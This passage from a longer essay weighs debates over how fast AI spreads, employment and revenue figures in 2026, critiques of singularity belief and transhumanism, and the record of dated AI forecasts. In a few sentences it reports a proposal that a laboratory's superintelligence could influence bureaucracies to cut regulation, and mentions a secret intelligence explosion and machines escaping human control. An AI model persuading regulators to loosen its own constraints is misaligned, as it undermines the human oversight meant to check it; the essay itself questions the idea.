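To use electricity, a factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors, wire the building and arrange a supply of power, whereas a person with a phone can try a new AI model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this easier access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and they think it explains why AI's spread feels so much faster than that of earlier technologies. People had years to get used to the idea of dial-up internet before they could afford it, but now they have to decide immediately whether to use each new AI tool.

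The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it buys a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask whether anything is missing. Companies can be careless too. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and soon afterwards millions of people were asking it factual questions as before.

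The two sides cite very different figures for doctors' use of chatbots. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions and respondents probably differed. Neither figure measures how often the answers changed doctors' minds, which is what one would need to know.

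Another reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach an employee how to use it, whereas an electric motor could not draw up plans for a better factory. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) suggests that developers could also get round the problem of unwritten knowledge by paying people to have their work recorded and training the next model on the recordings. The AI Futures Project adds that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades self-driving cars took might only reflect how badly present AI learns from experience.

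This weakens the argument from learning time, but some obstacles are about authority. A hospital that knows how to use an AI system may still need a regulator's permission and someone who is legally liable if it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project answers that laboratories with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That might work, but it depends on the superintelligence that is in dispute, and many people would see a machine that persuades regulators to loosen rules as a reason for stricter ones.

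The most serious reply is that AI laboratories can use their own models with almost no diffusion. The AI Futures Project expects the laboratories, governments and armed forces to matter most. People in a laboratory can use a model the same afternoon they invent it, with no customer to persuade and little regulation. David's factory owners did not use electric motors to invent better ones in any comparable way. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which shows that a great deal can change inside a company while most workplaces look the same.

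Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a better model still has to pass through all the later stages before it affects anyone. This is a good answer for employment but, as they accept, a much weaker one for harm. In May 2026, in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They rest their case about misuse on society's ability to defend itself instead. Slow diffusion could even make misuse more harmful if criminals adopt new tools sooner than the hospitals and power companies they attack.

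### Can "normal" mean anything?

Critics also complain that no outcome would count as abnormal. Thompson (2026), who admires the essay, lists in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* things that were normal for past technologies: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, early accidents and arms races between attack and defence. A world with all of these at once could be frightening and still fit the label "normal".

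The complaint is partly fair, because the thesis is too general to test as a description of how technology affects society. Narayanan and Kapoor nearly say so themselves. But they also make claims that could prove false, including that transforming the economy will take decades and that people working with AI will continue to outperform AI working alone at most tasks. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself.

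According to theahura, the only real disagreement left is whether AI will come to do everything a human can do, and do it better. If it does, theahura argues, there will be no jobs left for people. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people might still prefer a human judge or nurse, and the law might require one. But theahura's argument does help explain why the electrical precedent was reassuring, since workers could move to tasks that motors could not do when motors took over lifting and turning.

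### What the two camps agreed on

In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, wrote the first draft after a workshop where they had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The first five of its eleven points are mainly predictions, which start from a distinction between AI before and after "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

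Until strong AGI exists, they agree, AI is a normal technology. It spreads gradually, and people can usually move to other tasks when it takes over theirs. If somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, they agree that things will not be normal at all. In the meantime, they think AI might beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

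The other six points are about policy, and the two camps thought them sensible whichever forecast proved right. Among other things, they agreed that:

- nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems act as people intend;
- AI should not control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or government decisions;
- developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check them;
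- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

The remaining disagreement is about where strong AGI could come from. *AI 2027* argues that developers could produce it by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on the system and its surroundings together, so it can develop only through long experience in the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Their account is plausible, but it comes close to making a sudden arrival impossible by definition. If a laboratory built something with extraordinary abilities, they could reply that it was not yet strong AGI because nobody had used it for long enough.

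The agreement about dates lasted a year. In 2025 everyone who signed thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

### Jobs and money in 2026

American employment has so far behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In May 2026 Thompson reported that unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable to automation. In November unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000. Dario Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI might push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The first year passed without any sign of this, but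 the period he gave runs until May 2030.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss some 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The true figure could be lower because, as Narayanan argues, companies in financial trouble may prefer to blame AI. It could also be higher, since the count excludes jobs lost when companies stop hiring because of AI.

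Spending on AI has grown much faster than employment has changed. The AI Futures Project suggests that what people will pay for AI is the simplest measure of how much it matters to them. Fortune reports that Anthropic, which sells largely to businesses, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies are only experimenting. Even so, four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, less than a tenth of one per cent of world output.

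More than a billion people now use AI, but that number, like the 40% of American adults in 2024, includes anyone who asks an occasional question. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the technology scholar Lee Vinsel (2026) finds the way people adopt it "boring even". A few enthusiasts show what is possible, and other people try it and keep what works for them. His example is historians, who learn about AI tools for research from colleagues who already use them. This account doesn't show how fast people adopt AI, and a familiar process could still happen faster than it used to.

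### Faster scientists and longer queues

The best recent evidence about bottlenecks comes from scientific research. In September 2026 Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) report that nearly half of them used AI every day, and that they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when the early stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

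Research can speed up even as its backlog grows. Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. With AI it thinks of fifteen and tests eleven, so it tests 10% more, but its backlog grows by 48 hypotheses a year. If AI also helps the scientists choose the best eleven, the gain could be much larger than 10%. The seven-hour figure is less certain than the direction in which the backlogs moved, because the scientists estimated their own time savings and people often judge their own speed badly.

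The survey supports the view that faster thinking leaves other limits in place, as in the calculation about Amodei's compressed century. It doesn't show how long those limits will last. Factory owners eventually removed the shafts, and laboratories might similarly automate their experiments.

In mathematics, a later bottleneck is understanding a result once it has been proved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge. The computer-checkable version had 17.4 million lines, which Anthropic then used Claude to cut to 76,000. Checking such a proof requires a computer but no laboratory, so the result spread as fast as the news did, but people will take longer to understand it. Narayanan expects new jobs to appear for people who make AI's discoveries understandable to humans.

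### Which claims about speed have held

The claim that AI would reorganise work slowly has held so far, but claims about what AI could do and how soon it would affect AI research have held up less well. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, and that autumn they still thought researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself. Both judgements look dated now that AI writes most of the leading companies' code and speeds up their research. In July 2026 Narayanan accepted that some form of self-improvement was achievable in the laboratory.

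Both camps were too cautious about discovery. In their joint statement, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The theorems of 2026 would have badly surprised anyone who relied on that expectation, even though Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof means that it does not strictly count as independent, and one can argue about whether mathematics is a science. Agents that can complete a week's work in software would also have been a surprise, since both camps said that AI before strong AGI could not work alone for long periods.

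Open-ended research is the main exception. Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents problems that researchers had worked on but not yet made public, and the experts who reviewed the agents' papers unambiguously rejected them. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models.

Low unemployment in 2026 does little to decide between the two camps, because both predicted it. *AI 2027* also expected AI to spread gradually until strong AGI arrived. The historian Tom Scheinfeldt (2026), in *Briefly Noted for November 18, 2026*, complains that commentators judge technological change over far too short a period, when it takes generations. He is probably right about most technologies, but if so, four years with little visible change are not much evidence for his view either. Edison's power station opened in 1882, and four years later nobody could have told from the output of American factories what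 electricity would do to them.

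## Inherited hopes and missed dates

Some forecasts of the singularity are old enough to check. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but belief in the singularity has grown since then. Some scholars think people keep believing such forecasts after the dates pass because the forecasts express much older hopes. These scholars compare the singularity to religious expectations of sudden salvation, and trace transhumanism to eugenics.

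### Salvation by machine

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief that reappear in popular books about AI: people feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to live there in purified bodies. His main examples are Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and who look forward to a virtual world where uploaded minds live forever. They are as sure that evolution will bring this about as the early believers were that God would.

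Oliver Krüger, who also studies religion, compares Kurzweil's milestones on the way to the singularity to the signs that come before the last battle in the Book of Revelation. In *“The Singularity is near!”* (2021), he also points out that Edward Gibbon and Immanuel Kant believed in accelerating progress two centuries before Kurzweil. Revelation differs in describing the New Jerusalem in detail, whereas Vinge and Kurzweil say that people today cannot foresee what follows the singularity. In Jewish and Christian tradition, salvation also depends on how a person has lived, but Kurzweil's singularity would offer immortality to everyone alive.

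The comparison fits some forecasters much better than others. Vinge thought the singularity might wipe out humanity, and he did not promise anyone a new body. More expected people to become posthuman through decades of their own work, and in 2002 he warned against belief in a "Future Rapture", a secular version of the moment when some Christians expect God to carry them up to heaven. He knew advocates of longer life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. Kurzweil agreed that passivity was a mistake, but suggested that people might long for salvation because they anticipate the singularity. It is hard to imagine evidence for this, but his reply does show that we cannot tell from a resemblance alone which idea explains the other.

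Philosophers have had a similar argument about progress in general. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was Christian hope in a secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1966 that the idea of progress had its own sources, such as the success of astronomy, and only later took over the old religious question of what history as a whole is for. Blumenberg's account fits Kurzweil's books better than Löwith's. Kurzweil's figures for computing power come from engineering, while his claim that intelligence will spread through the universe and wake it up answers a religious question, and a reader can accept the figures without accepting that claim.

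### The charge of eugenics

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the more serious accusation that the values behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) are rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. They say that the racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists remain widespread among people who want to build AGI. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which can be properly tested for safety.

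Eugenicists tried to improve a population's inherited qualities by influencing who had children. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. Julian Huxley, once president of the Eugenics Society, is the most direct link between eugenics and transhumanism. An essay from the University of Fribourg concludes that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise".

Transhumanists usually reply that they want individuals to choose for themselves. Dunér quotes their FAQ, which says history has made them "deeply suspicious of collectively orchestrated change". This clearly separates them from the sterilisation laws, but less clearly from Huxley. In 1926 he already called it a travesty to associate eugenics with "eugenic policemen", and he later proposed that couples could have children by selected sperm donors. Dunér also notes that one modern argument closely resembles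 an older one. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer suggested that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child they had deliberately planned in this way. In 2003 Nick Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy.

Dunér prefers the term "eugenic impulse", which the historian Nathaniel Comfort uses for the wish to relieve suffering and to perfect people. The term explains the continuity without implying that every transhumanist is an heir to forced sterilisation. However, it also applies to much of modern medicine. Parents who have never heard of Huxley accept prenatal tests for genetic disorders, so the impulse can't distinguish transhumanists from everyone else.

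The link from eugenics to AGI is weaker still. The Chinese company DeepSeek also wants to build AGI, and commercial and national rivalry seem to explain its aims better than Anglo-American eugenics does. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It may help a historian to trace who influenced whom, but people who belong to one of the seven movements don't necessarily share the values of the other six.

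### What an origin can tell us

The history of religion cannot settle whether machines will escape human control, and Krüger says his study does not assess whether the singularity is feasible. Cosmology offers a parallel. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis. The resemblance was real, but it had no bearing on whether Lemaître was right, and the discovery of faint radiation from the early universe in the 1960s persuaded most astronomers that the universe had a hot, dense beginning.

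The origin of a belief can still affect how far we should trust the people who hold it. If they would have expected a singularity whatever the evidence, their number is not evidence that one is likely. Hopes may also influence the dates people predict. Krüger describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had found that futurists tended to predict immortality for around the time they would turn 70.

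Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a similar suspicion on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no general tendency for forecasters to place it just within their own lifetimes. Experts and non-experts alike often put it about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. Good and Kurzweil don't fit Maes's pattern either, since Good was 84 at the end of the twentieth century and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045.

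Origins matter more for aims than for forecasts, because no observation can refute an aim. People once used the aim of improving humanity to rank one another, which is a good reason to ask who defines improvement now. But the answer has to come from present practice. For example, researchers can find out that genetic scores for embryos work better for some ancestries than for others without knowing anything about Huxley.

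### How expectations attract money

The sociology of expectations studies what forecasts do in the present instead of whether they will come true, much as Nikolas Rose treats visions of a new age as something to explain. Dayna Jeffrey's doctoral dissertation, *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation* (2025), applies this approach to transhumanism. She interviewed transhumanists, as well as engineers, scientists and innovators, to find out how visions of the future affect research and investment. She argues that transhumanism is flexible enough to let very different people work together, although this also makes it fragment. The same flexibility may help it survive missed dates, since someone who gives up hope of uploading can still hope for longer life.

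Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, described in the 1990s how promises can turn into requirements. Researchers promise a new capability, funders adopt it as a goal, and competitors have to pursue it or fall behind. Something like this happened with Moore's law. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set targets for future chips, and its suppliers planned their work around them. The regular trend that Kurzweil extended was therefore partly the result of companies keeping to an agreed timetable.

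It is harder to show that any particular vision brought in the money. Geraci (2010) says in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led the US Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But federal spending had already grown from $464 million in 2001 to about $860 million in 2003, the year Kurzweil addressed Congress. Singularity University, a private school that Kurzweil co-founded, is a better example. It opened on a NASA site with money from Google, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

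Visions can attract money without much influence on daily research. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

Expectations do most to make a forecast come true when the obstacle is a lack of money. Investors who expected powerful AI paid for the chips that helped to make it powerful. Those who expect a cure for ageing can fund laboratories and trials, but they can't shorten the time it takes volunteers to age.

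### Becker against Kurzweil, and Wood's reply

The science writer Adam Becker thinks Kurzweil's dates deserve no such investment. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he criticises Kurzweil for treating a supposed law of accelerating returns as proof that the singularity is inevitable. According to Wood's hostile review, *The most dangerous book about AI ever written* (2025), Becker also argues that superintelligence would require a detailed copy of the human brain, that intelligence is not a single quantity, and that exponential trends slow down or stop.

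Becker also points to failed predictions, which are easy to find. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers, and that by 2019 life expectancy would be over 100. Kurzweil later graded his own predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong asked volunteers to grade the predictions for 2019, they judged more than half false.

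David Wood, a futurist who has written his own book about the singularity, agrees that many enthusiasts are too sure of their dates, but he thinks critics make the opposite mistake by rejecting the whole idea. He considers Becker's argument about the brain out of date because developers now train AI systems without first understanding how people think. He also argues that AI doesn't have to follow a smooth curve, as long as it reaches the point where it can improve the design of further AI. Wood imagines a chimpanzee telling the others not to worry about humans, since no single quantity makes humans superior to chimpanzees. He also complains that Becker sets aside Bostrom's views on AI because of Bostrom's remarks about race, another case of judging a claim by its source.

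The evidence supports Wood about the brain. In 2002 Kurzweil expected researchers to reverse-engineer the human brain by 2029, in enough detail to recreate its mental powers. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons, so Kurzweil's forecast will almost certainly fail. AI has nevertheless learned to prove famous theorems. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date but largely wrong about the method.

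Becker has the better case against inevitability. Wood shows that AI could reach a tipping point without progress following a smooth curve, but not when it would do so or whether the feedback would then be strong enough to sustain itself.

### The dated forecasts

Two forecasts from 2026 give probabilities or medians instead of confidently predicting a single date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the views of AI experts and of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The AI Futures Project gave much earlier dates in its November update, largely because of its new estimate of how much AI speeds up research.

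| Forecast | What it predicted | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | By 2000 | Missed |
| Vinge (1993) | The means to create superhuman intelligence | Within 30 years; a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 | 2023 missed; 2030 open |
| More (2002) | A surge to a posthuman condition | Not before 2020, probably by 2100, best guess around 2050 | Open |
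| Kurzweil (2005) | Human-level AI, then the singularity | 2029 and 2045 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2024) | The same, with brains connected to the cloud on the way | 2029 and 2045; the 2030s for the connection | Open |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel (June 2026) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens this century | Open |
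| AI Futures Project (November 2026) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Open |

Whether a forecast missed its date can be disputed. Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea* (2025) says that Vinge was wrong about 2023 but right about the general direction. A defender could argue that the date was right too, because Vinge predicted only the "means" of creating superhuman intelligence. If today's methods eventually produce it with enough computing power, the means may already have existed in 2023.

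Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true also depends on its wording. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours. In an easier 2025 version with five-minute conversations, people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil could well win his bet. But Becker quotes him as saying that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", which would presumably include physical work such as repairing a roof. Kurzweil's 1999 book also predicted that hardly anyone would work in manufacturing, farming or transport by 2029. That looks very unlikely to come true, since about a quarter of the world's workers still farm.

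A forecast's deadline can also move. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil tells readers that the first superhuman AI is probably closer to them than the release of his 2012 book, *How to Create a Mind*, so the deadline moves two years later for each year a reader waits to read it. The deadline was early 2036 for someone who read the forecast when it came out in June 2024, and is early 2041 for someone who reads it in December 2026.

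The same book's forecast for the brain is easier to check. Smith reports in the review *The Singularity is Nearer* that Kurzweil expects people to extend their brains into the cloud by the 2030s and become much more intelligent. Within about thirteen years, this would require a very different kind of device from present implants.

### Slow biology and hasty sceptics

People who expected a revolution in biology rather than computing have missed dates too. In *The Biotech Century* (1998), Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of genetic engineering, expected life to change more in a few decades than it had in the previous thousand years. In 2001 Francis Collins, who led the public Human Genome Project, and his colleague Victor McKusick thought drugs designed from genetic knowledge would probably be available for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. Some such drugs exist, including treatments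 for high cholesterol, but they have not transformed care for those three conditions. Doctors began the first approved trial of gene therapy in 1990, but the United States did not approve a gene therapy for an inherited disease until 2017. Forecasters who expect gradual progress evidently can also expect it too soon.

Sceptics about AI have often made the opposite error. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In 2014 the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio said describing an image would be among the most intellectually challenging tasks for a machine. A month later, according to *We Are the Borg* in The American Scholar, Google released a program that could do it.

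In 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. Geraci found that most contributors thought a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them expected this to take at least centuries. Nobody has built a machine that equals the brain in every respect, so they may still be right. But within 18 years AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations, and "centuries" would be hard to defend today.

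These examples do not show how often sceptics are wrong, because people remember the embarrassing cases and forget the sceptics who were right. Optimists have also made embarrassing predictions, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. A fair comparison of sceptics and optimists would need a complete set of their forecasts, recorded before anyone knew the results.

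### Which ways of forecasting have worked

Trend lines have worked best for the quantities they measure. Kurzweil was broadly right that computing would become vastly cheaper, but wrong when he inferred from this how people would work or how long they would live. Forecasts based on a mechanism are weaker on timing. Good described how machines might help to design better machines long before they did, but he had no basis in his argument for estimating how long it would take to build the first one.

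More's forecast has survived partly because it allows eighty years for the change. This is an honest way to express uncertainty, but it is of little use to someone planning for the next ten years. Sceptics who said that machines were nowhere near performing a particular mental task have mostly been wrong. Doubts about how soon technology would change medicine or employment have been much more accurate.

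The advantage of probabilities is that people can score them. But the institute's medians assume that the milestone arrives this century, so they leave out any chance that it comes later or never. The AI Futures Project's estimates apply unless governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. They might do so because they take the forecast seriously, which could make it fail.

The end of 2027 will be an early test, although it may settle less than people expect. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives a 50% chance that its milestone arrives by then, a more cautious panel gives 2%, and a reader trusts both equally. If the milestone doesn't arrive, the reader should be about 66% confident that the panel is the better guide. If it does, the reader should be about 96% confident in the AI Futures Project. A missed milestone would therefore be only modest evidence against the early forecast, much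 weaker than the evidence a success would give against the cautious one.
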